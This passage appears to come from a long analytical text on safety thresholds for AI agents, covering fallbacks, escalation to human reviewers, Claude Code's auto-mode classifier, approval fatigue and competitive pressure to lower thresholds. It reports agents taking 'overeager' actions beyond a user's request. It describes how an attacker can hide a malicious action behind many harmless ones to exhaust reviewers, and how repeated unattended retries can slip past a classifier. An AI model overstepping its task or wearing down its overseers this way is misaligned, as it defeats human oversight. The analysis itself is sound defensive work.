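Gathering information can be risky too. Shang and colleagues found that when no safe path existed, most of the unsafe actions frontier models took were either carrying out the request or gathering more information. During a migration, for example, a large query meant to check the data could lock a table that the instruments need.

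Partial completion works when the parts are independent. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes safety constraints for a task, searches for candidates that meet them, and halts if none does. In the paper's example, an agent asked to delete a list of tasks, one of which is protected, skips the protected task and deletes the others. Without the constraints, it tries to remove the protection. In simulated tool-use tasks with GPT-4, the method cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7%, while the helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28. A defence designed against jailbreaks also reached 7%, but helpfulness fell to 4.17. GPT-4 itself judged which behaviour was unsafe.

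When the parts of a task depend on each other, completing only those that pass can be worse than completing none. If a bank transfer consists of a withdrawal and a deposit, and only the withdrawal passes, the agent should do neither. It needs to evaluate the partial plan separately, including the state it would leave behind.

An alternative needs a similar check, and the agent should normally propose it before carrying it out. The administrator might welcome a suggestion to move old files to backup storage but object if the agent moved them without asking, because the backup disk may be meant for something else.

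When no text answer passes, a system can give a less detailed one. OpenAI calls its version of this safe completions and used it to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its earlier models were trained to comply or refuse based on the request, whereas safe-completion training judges the answer. It penalises answers that violate the safety policy, more heavily for serious violations, and rewards the rest for helpfulness. A refusal that suggests safe alternatives can count as helpful. If a user asks which cleaning products make toxic gas, a model could name the combinations to avoid and explain first aid without giving quantities. But several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, so the evaluator may have to consider the whole conversation. For actions, an agent can instead choose one with a smaller scope, such as listing the files in a directory rather than deleting it.

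### Routing the request to another model

A provider can also pass a refused request to a model with less dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from October 2026, explains how this works in the company's apps. Classifiers check each request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, along with any files and search results the model reads. Requests for help with generating exploits may go to the older Opus 4.8, and some biology requests sent to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5 instead. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The second model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The apps don't switch models for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

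According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documentation as of November 2026, developers who use the company's API have to turn on routing to fallback models. They can accept Anthropic's recommended fallback for each type of refusal or list up to three models to try in order. If every model declines, the refusal stands.

OpenAI has used several approaches. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. In June 2026, an OpenAI help page said that some users waiting for a safety check could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, and that OpenAI would not switch models without telling them. The July 2026 version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that the product holds an answer during the check and then releases or withholds it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* (November 2026) describes error messages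 and temporary loss of access, but no rerouting, for the company's specialised cybersecurity models.

Routing a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the extra help a very capable model could give. Anthropic gives this reason for sending flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. Routing doesn't make a bad action safer, though. If no command for the shared server passes, a weaker generator will probably propose worse ones, and the threshold may not be calibrated for that generator.

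### Choosing a stopping point before the task begins

Doing nothing is easiest to justify before the task starts. If an agent refuses to migrate a database or lift a pan off the hob, the old database still works and the pan stays where it is, so only the benefit of the task is lost. Once the agent has started, stopping may be one of its worst options, and it would have to find an acceptable way out with the same generator and evaluator that just failed to produce an acceptable next step.

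A designer can avoid this by planning points where the agent can stop without causing harm. In the migration, the agent would first copy the data while every instrument still wrote to the old database. It could stop at any time during this stage, because nobody would depend on the copy. After checking the copy, it would pause the instruments, transfer the last measurements and switch all the instruments to the new database together. It would keep the old database until the administrator was satisfied with the new one.

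Suppose the migration takes 50 steps, and at each step there is an independent 2% chance that no candidate passes. The chance of getting stuck at some step is 64%. If the agent can stop safely except during the three steps of the switch to the new database, the chance of getting stuck where it can't stop safely is 6%. Before the first of those three steps, the agent should have a passing candidate for each of them and a tested way to return to the old database.

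The provider's safeguards can also interrupt a task. Notebookcheck reported that the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra could slow, pause or stop ordinary work in ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic warns that a refusal can arrive after the model has produced part of its output, and tells developers to discard that part. Discarding the text doesn't undo changes that commands from earlier steps have already made to the database. With routing switched on, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so a different generator might finish the migration.

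For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to deny unauthorised actions, pause risky ones for human approval, and "fail closed when review is unavailable". Failing closed means blocking an action when nobody can check it. This is good advice when the agent is at a safe stopping point, but failing closed during the switch would leave the instruments paused or the data split. The agent should confirm that review will be available before it begins the switch.

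The robot should likewise choose a clear, heatproof surface within reach before it lifts the pan. It has to check the surface again before setting the pan down, because someone may have since put a tea towel there.

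## Passing the decision to a human

An agent that stops safely still leaves the disk full. It can escalate by passing the decision to the administrator, who may know something that would settle it. Escalation helps only if she judges the case better than the agent does and her answer is worth the time it takes.

### Two cutoffs

With a single threshold, the agent either runs a command or falls back. A second threshold adds the option of asking a person. The agent runs the command if the probability p that the command is acceptable is above the upper threshold, refuses if p is below the lower one, and asks a person if p is in between.

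The gains and losses from each choice determine both cutoffs. As before, G is the gain from a good command and L is the loss from a bad one. Refusing is worth 0, and c is the loss from asking, including the person's time and any delay. Suppose first that the person always judges correctly. She stops every bad command, so asking is worth pG − c.

- Asking is better than refusing when pG − c > 0, or p > c/G.
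- Asking is better than acting when pG − c > pG − (1 − p)L, or p < 1 − c/L.

With G = 1, L = 9 and c = 0.1, the agent should ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.99. Without a person to ask, its threshold would be 0.90. It should therefore ask the administrator before deleting the home directory, where p is 0.71. It should not ask about clearing the package cache, because a mistake there would lose only 0.05, less than the 0.1 lost by asking.

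Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer approves a fraction a of acceptable commands and a fraction b of unacceptable ones, the expected value of asking is apG − b(1 − p)L − c.

| Reviewer | Approves acceptable commands | Approves unacceptable commands | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| Careful | 95% | 10% | 0.54 and 0.98 |
| Approves almost everything | 98% | 90% | Never |

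A designer without good estimates of p can sort actions by type instead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests a scheme in which low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones require approval and some are never allowed.

### Learning to defer

Whether a machine should ask a human depends on how much more likely the human is to decide correctly. The machine's uncertainty is a poor guide, because the human may be just as unsure. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine decides case x correctly, and h(x) the probability that the human does. Let k be the burden of asking, as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. The machine should hand over the case when h(x) − m(x) > k. Here are four invented cases with k = 0.05.

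| Decision | Agent is right | Administrator is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to clear the package cache | 98% | 99% | Agent |
| Whether to delete an old home directory | 60% | 95% | Administrator |
| Whether to run a 400-line script that is new to both | 60% | 55% | Agent |
| Whether to copy files to a disk that she plans to replace today | 90% | 99% | Administrator |

An agent that asked whenever it was less than 80% sure would get the last two cases wrong. It would ask the administrator about the script, which the administrator can't help with, and it would copy the files without asking. An agent that used the cost formula to decide about the script without asking would refuse to run it.

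Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this approach learning to defer in 2018. They trained the model together with the rule for handing over cases, so the model could specialize in the cases it would keep. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more label the model can choose, with a penalty that depends on whether the human gets the case right.

Training the model together with the rule for passing cases to a person can make a large difference. Suppose half the cases are about software and half about people's data, and a person is right on 75% of the software cases and 90% of the data cases. A small model can be trained to reach either 80% on both or 95% on software and 60% on data. The first version is better on its own, averaging 80% against 77.5%. But if the person takes the data cases, the team is right on 85% of cases with the first version and 92.5% with the second.

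The method needs records of human decisions, but an agent that already escalates collects them only for the cases it hands over. The developer can fill the gap by sending reviewers a small random sample of the other cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, notes that most work on deferral also assumes that a reviewer's skill never changes. An exception is FALCON, which models fatigue. Another method, DeCCaF, keeps each person's error rate fixed but limits how many cases they receive.

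### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an alternative in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. In August, it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page from September 2026, sets out the order of the checks. The user's rules come first, and can allow particular commands, forbid them, or require asking the user first. Reading files and editing most files in the working directory need no further approval. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate language model.

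Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Without that output, it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

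When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides whether to approve the action. If they approve it, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the total.

Auto mode therefore has one cutoff rather than two, and it normally involves a person only when the agent keeps failing. A user who wants a middle range of actions to go to a person has to create it with rules that require asking.

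The system originally ended the run at either limit if no user was present. By September, the documentation described a different rule, where the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

### What the classifier and users catch

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

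| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is overeager, these rates mean the second stage avoids about 780 false blocks for each extra overeager action it lets through. The 17% comes from about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

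Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

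The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, so adding the testers to the classifier would have gained less than one percentage point. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

With the earlier costs, a reviewer who approves every acceptable command and catches 13.6% of bad ones is worth asking only when p is between about 0.90 and 0.92. If the reviewer catches only 5% of bad commands, asking is never the best choice.

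All these figures come from the company that sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people who may have differed in other ways too. Anthropic also found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those with auto mode, involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. These were ordinary sessions rather than a randomised trial, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

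Outside tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found miss rates as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Miss rates on ambiguous requests are a poor guide to ordinary work, but they matter for escalation because a user could clarify such requests in a sentence.

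Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about its customers, an engineer at the software firm Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

### Independent evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less attention as they pile up. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't establish fatigue, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, which is more telling than the approval rate alone.

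*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study run independently of the companies that sell agents. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

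One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven overreaching ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Group | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 59.6% | 40% |
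| Decided what the model escalated | 53.9% | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 39.6% | 67% |

Better detection could not have helped the second group, because the model flagged every overreaching action and people still let almost half of them through. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway.

A session of about 11 minutes is too short to test fatigue. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions, since at least 84% in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read plain-language descriptions and seven of the 18 actions were overreaching, while each tester saw one bad command among many ordinary ones.

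*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often careful review prevents damage.

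Few studies measure fatigue directly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. Of these studies, Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts comes closest to testing this.

### How much one reviewer can handle

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and escalate 2% of them. At three minutes each, the 200 cases take ten hours to review. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break handles 160 cases and leaves 40. After five days the backlog is 200 cases, more than a full day's work.

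Waits can be long even when the reviewer keeps up. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and cases of varying length, the average time from question to answer is the average review time divided by the share of the day the reviewer is free. With reviews that average three minutes, that is six minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time and 30 minutes for one who is busy 90% of the time.

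Reviewing faster saves time, but reviewers then use less of the judgement that the company pays them for. If ten of the day's 200 cases are unacceptable, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 95% of the time but lets all ten through.

A designer can instead assign a penalty, c, to each request for review and raise it until the reviewer has time for the remaining cases. With a perfect reviewer and the earlier values of G and L, raising c from 0.1 to 0.3 narrows the range for asking from 0.10–0.99 to 0.30–0.97, which removes the cases where asking gains least. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built an early substitute for auto mode that approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At 10,000 actions a day, escalating 10% would take 50 hours of review a day, at three minutes per action.

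Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue changes the best escalation rate. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. A language model scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and the simulation compared cutoffs for escalating them.

| Cases before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
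|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe because reviewers spent attention on harmless cases and had too little left for dangerous ones. This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve that Turan did not fit to real people, and the 125 actions were deliberately difficult.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26% of routine actions, it didn't succeed until the attacker had used about 100 harmless actions.

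### Hard cases and what the reviewer needs to see

Escalated cases are harder than average because the agent has already dealt with the easy ones. Suppose 90% of commands are easy and 10% are hard, and a reviewer judges 99% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones correctly. Her accuracy on a random sample is 96.6%. If four in five escalated commands are hard, it falls to about 80%. A developer who sets the cutoffs using the 96.6% figure will overestimate her accuracy on escalated cases, so it has to be measured on those cases.

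People may also disagree about the right answer. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions in each role. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may differ less, but the outcome of an escalation could still depend on who is on duty.

Many approval prompts display the command and leave the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. For the home directory, the administrator needs something closer to this:

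> This action would permanently delete 310 GB of files belonging to a colleague who last logged in 90 days ago. The agent found no other copy. You asked for 200 GB of free space and did not mention personal files. If you don't answer, the agent will leave the disk as it is.

The message to the reviewer states the action's effect, whether anyone can reverse it, how it relates to the request and what happens if no one replies, but it doesn't recommend an answer. Anthropic withholds the agent's arguments from the classifier because they can be persuasive, and a tired person may be just as easy to persuade. The reviewer can ask for the agent's reasons after reading the facts.

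Clear wording may not be enough, since people approved many actions outside the task even when Yan's prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved. Grouping related steps may help more. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people consider one decision about a whole approach more carefully than 50 decisions about its parts, though a plan may also contain more to object to. The agent would need to ask again if a later step went beyond the plan.

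### More than yes or no

In the disk example, a reviewer who can only approve or reject the four commands can free at most 40 gigabytes safely. If the administrator can supply her own action, she can free 250 by moving old project files to backup storage. She could also narrow the task to files that people can download again, or cancel it because a new disk arrives tomorrow. Even if she only knows that the home directory holds the only copy, telling the agent will improve its next set of candidates.

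These options change the cutoffs. Suppose the administrator uses her own solution, worth A, whenever the agent's command is unacceptable. Asking is then worth pG + (1 − p)A − c. With A = 0.5 and c = 0.1, asking is worth 0.4 even when p = 0, so the lower cutoff disappears. An agent whose four commands have no realistic chance of being acceptable should refuse to run them but still tell the administrator that it is stuck.

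*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides human involvement into clarification (supplying missing information), feedback (correcting a draft or plan) and control (approving, vetoing, changing or taking over an action). It tests five language models in six settings, including airline bookings and programming. Agents that worked with a person as an equal partner completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the person more authority than that brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse.

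In one example, a customer wants the cheapest economy flights. An agent working alone keeps the business-class cabin and changes the booking without permission. An agent that asks about the cabin and gets approval for the change completes the task correctly. Putting the person in charge also works, but takes 50% more turns.

The agent should also check a person's corrections. If the administrator types the path of the wrong directory, the agent should detect that the directory is in use and ask again. Her approval should cover only the action she saw, so agreeing to delete one old directory doesn't authorise the agent to delete the next.

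### Slow and absent reviewers

Asking becomes less worthwhile the longer the agent has to wait for an answer. Suppose asking reduces the payoff by c, which starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 for each hour of delay. With G = 1 and L = 9, c reaches 0.9 after eight hours. The two cutoffs then meet, and even a perfect reviewer is no longer worth waiting for. If the agent has a question at 11 p.m. and nobody will read it until after 7 a.m., it should use p alone to decide whether to act or refuse.

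A shorter wait doesn't have to hold up the whole task. The agent can clear the cache while it waits for an answer about the home directory, as long as the two don't affect each other. It should check the situation again before acting on a late answer. At 6 p.m., an administrator might approve emptying the scratch directory while it is idle, but a new job may be writing to it by the time the agent reads her reply.

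Silence must not count as approval, or the agent would have the most freedom when nobody is watching. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that denies any action that would otherwise require asking a human. The administrator decides beforehand what the agent may do, and the agent never waits for an answer.

The change to auto mode's unattended runs involves a tradeoff. Ending the run after three blocks could leave a task half finished because of a few false alarms. Letting it continue avoids that but removes the limit on how often the agent can try. If the classifier independently misses 17% of unacceptable actions, at least one of three attempts gets through 43% of the time, and at least one of ten gets through 84%. Successive attempts at the same goal are probably similar, so the real increase may be smaller, but an unattended agent still needs a limit on blocked attempts.

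A second reviewer can cover for the first. If each has an independent 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, the chance that at least one does is 96%. But the second reviewer may not know whose data is in the home directory, and a guess is no better than the agent's own estimate, so the agent should accept "I don't know" as a reason to leave the directory alone.

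## Pressure to lower the threshold

When every candidate fails and nobody is available to decide, the easiest way to let an agent continue is to lower its threshold. People often lower their own standards after a disappointing search, and the economist Herbert Simon included this in a theory of how people choose.

### Aspirations that fall when a search fails

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replaced the perfectly rational chooser of economics with someone of limited knowledge and computing ability. This person sets an aspiration level, the lowest result they would find satisfactory, and takes the first option that reaches it rather than comparing every option. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon called this satisficing in a paper published the next year.

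When no option reaches the aspiration level, people may lower it, according to Simon, so that an option they would have turned down becomes satisfactory. They may also look for options they hadn't considered, which he called the more persistent response. He once gave students and friends a business problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the choices he allowed and tried to invent less risky ones.

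Lowering the threshold after failures would be dangerous on the shared server. Suppose the agent starts with a threshold of 0.90, lowers it by 0.05 after each failed pool, and keeps getting pools like the first one. On the fifth pool the threshold is 0.70, and the agent runs the command that scored 0.71, which deletes the home directory. An agent with this rule always acts eventually, just as best-of-N does. It also lowers the threshold most on tasks where many pools have failed, which are the tasks where a passing command deserves the least trust.

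Simon's paper also contains a case where a falling threshold makes sense. A person selling a house sets a lowest acceptable price each day. Suppose a different buyer comes on each of four days and offers between $300,000 and $400,000, with every amount equally likely. If the house is still unsold after that, a dealer will pay $300,000. The seller does best by accepting no less than about $370,000 on the first day, $362,500 on the second and $350,000 on the third, and taking any offer on the fourth.

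The seller could write down this whole schedule before the first buyer arrives. The price falls because fewer buyers remain, which makes it riskier to turn an offer down. Low offers don't change the schedule, because the seller already knew how likely they were.

A seller who doesn't know the market is in a different position, since a week of low offers may show that the house is worth less than they hoped. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and found the same division. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities, but it can be highly effective when they don't. An administrator can likewise learn from a week of rejected commands that the generator is weak or the task is hard. But the safety threshold depends on how much a colleague would lose if the agent deleted the wrong directory, which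 she can't learn from the rejections.

### Lowering the goal instead of the safety standard

Some AI safety researchers have designed agents that pursue aspirations instead of maximising a score. In the simplest version, the user sets a target for the average value of some quantity, such as the number of apples a household robot brings home. The agent works out the lowest and highest averages it could achieve, then picks actions that keep the target within reach. If the target lies in that range and the agent's model of the world is correct, it provably meets the target on average.

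In one example, a robot can walk to the market and buy three or six apples, take a bus that arrives before closing time two-thirds of the time, or stay at home. Walking can average 3 to 6 apples, the bus 2 to 4, and staying at home 0. If the target is an average of 2.5 apples, the robot keeps that target for the bus, raises it to 3 for walking and lowers it to 0 for staying at home. It can then take the bus, or walk with probability 5/6 and stay at home otherwise. Both plans average 2.5 apples.

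If the user asks for eight apples, the guarantee no longer applies, because no plan yields more than six. The basic algorithm needs at least one action that can meet or exceed the target, so it has no step for this case. A designer could extend the rule for single actions, which moves the target to the nearest achievable value, and so lower the target from eight to six. But the robot would then buy as many apples as it could, like the maximising agents the design is meant to replace.

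Settling for six apples instead of eight does no harm, but lowering a safety standard to fit the best available plan would be much worse. If that plan had a 60% chance of destroying somebody's data, the agent would treat a 60% risk as acceptable.

Some choices involve several goals with no common scale, such as a job's salary and the climate where it is located. For these choices, Simon suggested setting a separate aspiration level for each goal and calling an option satisfactory only if it reaches all of them.

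In the disk example, one level would be 200 gigabytes of free space and the other would be the safety threshold for each command. If the agent lowers the free-space level to 40 gigabytes, it can clear the package cache, a command that already meets its safety threshold of 0.20, and tell the administrator how much space is still missing. If it lowers the safety threshold for deletions to 0.70, it can delete the home directory. A designer can safely let the agent lower the free-space level by itself, but not the safety threshold.

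### What a lower cutoff implies

The safety threshold is (L + F) / (L + G), where L is the loss from a bad action, G is the gain from a good one and F is the value of the fallback. Anyone who proposes lowering the threshold should be able to say which of these quantities has changed, and by how much. The table starts from L = 9, G = 1 and F = 0, and shows how much one quantity would have to change, with the other two fixed, to justify each threshold.

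| Cutoff | Loss from a bad command (L) | Gain from a good command (G) | Value of the fallback (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2.25 | −1 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 3.9 | −2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 9 | −4 |

Unless the gain or the fallback has changed, lowering the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.80 implies that the loss from a bad command is 4 instead of 9. If the loss is still 9, each additional command that passes has an expected value between −1 and 0.

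Sometimes the claim is true. The agent may have started taking snapshots before each deletion, which reduces L. The administrator may have gone home while the disk fills up, which reduces F.

The evaluator may also turn out to be too harsh, in which case the developer can lower the score cutoff and still require a 0.90 probability that a command is acceptable. Suppose an expert checks 29 commands that scored close to 0.80, each from a different task, and finds them all acceptable. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such commands are acceptable, and can set the cutoff at 0.80.

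A run of failed candidates is a good reason to check whether the evaluator or its cutoff is wrong, but it doesn't prove that either is. An expert can label a sample of the rejected commands as acceptable or bad. If most are acceptable, the evaluator or its cutoff needs correcting, but if most are bad, most of the rejections were correct.

Failures can legitimately lower the threshold in only one way, by making further search less attractive. Suppose the agent expects drawing another pool to be worth 0.5, so F is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.95. After several failures, it may conclude that searching is worthless. Its best fallback is then to stop, which is worth 0, and the threshold falls to 0.90. The house seller reasons the same way. But however many pools fail, the threshold never drops below the level set by the best remaining fallback.

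The test should cover the whole change in the cutoff since somebody last estimated the losses. Ten cuts of 0.02 would each look trivial, but together they would lower the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.70, which implies that the loss from a bad command has fallen from 9 to 2.3.

### The competitive argument

Companies that sell AI systems have another reason to lower their thresholds, because a less careful rival may attract their users. A company can present this as a safety argument with three premises:

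1. A strict threshold makes a system less useful, or delays its release.
2. Some users therefore move to less careful rivals.
3. The rivals' systems do enough extra harm that total harm ends up higher than if the careful company had lowered its threshold.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that a new monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the inference computing it covered. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases. Users also lose when a system rejects good work. Rho and Lee's stricter thresholds, for example, discarded about a third of the acceptable results.

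However, developers can often reduce false rejections without letting more bad actions through. In preliminary results from Asif and colleagues, models that completed more prohibited tasks generally also refused more permitted ones, so the safer models were often the more useful ones. A stricter threshold has to reduce usefulness only when the developer can't improve the evaluator any further.

The cost formula already includes false rejections, because G is what users lose when the system discards a good action. A company that has set its threshold correctly can't cite that loss again as a reason to lower it, so it has to justify any further reduction by what happens after users leave.

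The evidence for the second premise is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports are consistent with a company rushing, but they don't show that users abandon careful products.

Users notice every false rejection but rarely notice the harm a threshold prevented, so a strict product may seem worse than it is. But a user who would bear the loss has a reason to prefer caution. The Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for live infrastructure chose a stricter check than the product requires. That reason is weaker when other people bear the loss, so the administrator might well switch to an agent that deletes her colleagues' files more freely. The second premise is therefore most plausible where users are least likely to demand safety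 themselves.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the numbers. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 tasks, with a loss of 9 for each unacceptable action and 1 for each false rejection.

| | Unacceptable actions | False rejections | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company, strict threshold | 5 | 100 | 145 |
| Careful company, lowered threshold | 15 | 40 | 175 |
| Less careful rival | 30 | 10 | 280 |

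Without competition, the strict threshold is better. Now suppose that a share s of users would leave because of it, and that all of them would stay if the company lowered its threshold. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the total losses in the three rows. Lowering the threshold reduces the overall loss when

(1 − s)h₁ + s h₃ > h₂, or s > (h₂ − h₁) / (h₃ − h₁).

With these figures, the lower threshold does better only if more than 30/135 of users, or 22%, would leave over the strict one. If only 10% would leave, the strict threshold does better, with a loss of 158.5 against 175. Counting false rejections strengthens the competitive argument here, because the share would have to exceed 40% if we counted only unacceptable actions. If a bad action loses 99 instead of 9, the required share rises from 22% to 39%.

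The calculation assumes that a lower threshold would keep every user, which favors the argument for lowering it. If 10% would leave even with a lower threshold, lowering it would help only if the strict threshold drove away more than 30% in total.

It also assumes that the rival does nothing in response. Suppose two companies of equal size both start with the strict threshold, and each lowers it for fear of losing users to the other. Neither gains users, and the loss per 1,000 tasks rises from 145 to 175 at both, although each could truthfully say that its threshold is at least as strict as the other's.

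### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

Developers apply thresholds to whole models as well as single actions. The candidate is then a model the company wants to train or release, the evaluator is a set of tests and reviewers, and the fallback is to hold the model back.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

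The framework also has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may make the change only if it

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
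- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted OpenAI's statement that it may adjust its requirements. The statement comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which gives most of the conditions in the next sentence.

The cost formula supports the clause, because L should count only the harm an action adds. If attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards prevent less harm but still block legitimate users.

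But judging risk in this way turns a fixed threshold into a relative one. Suppose a company will release a model only if it adds at most 1 unit of risk. Its new model has weak safeguards and would add 10 units, so the company holds it back. A rival then releases a similar model with no safeguards, and most attackers use that one. The first company's model would now add only 0.8 units, so it passes, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. Whether a model meets the limit therefore depends on the other models available, just as a command's place in the best quarter depends on the other commands in the pool.

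Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews models, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions above don't apply to that assessment.

Staying more protective than the rival is a weak condition by itself. For example, three companies of equal size might have models that cause 5, 5 and 30 units of harm. If the two careful companies relaxed their safeguards until each caused 29 units, both would still be more protective than the third, but average harm per company would rise from about 13 units to about 29.

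The condition on overall risk should prevent this, as long as companies measure the increase from a fixed starting point. If they measure it from the latest baseline, each small increase becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the risk by 2.6.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's earlier fallback, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

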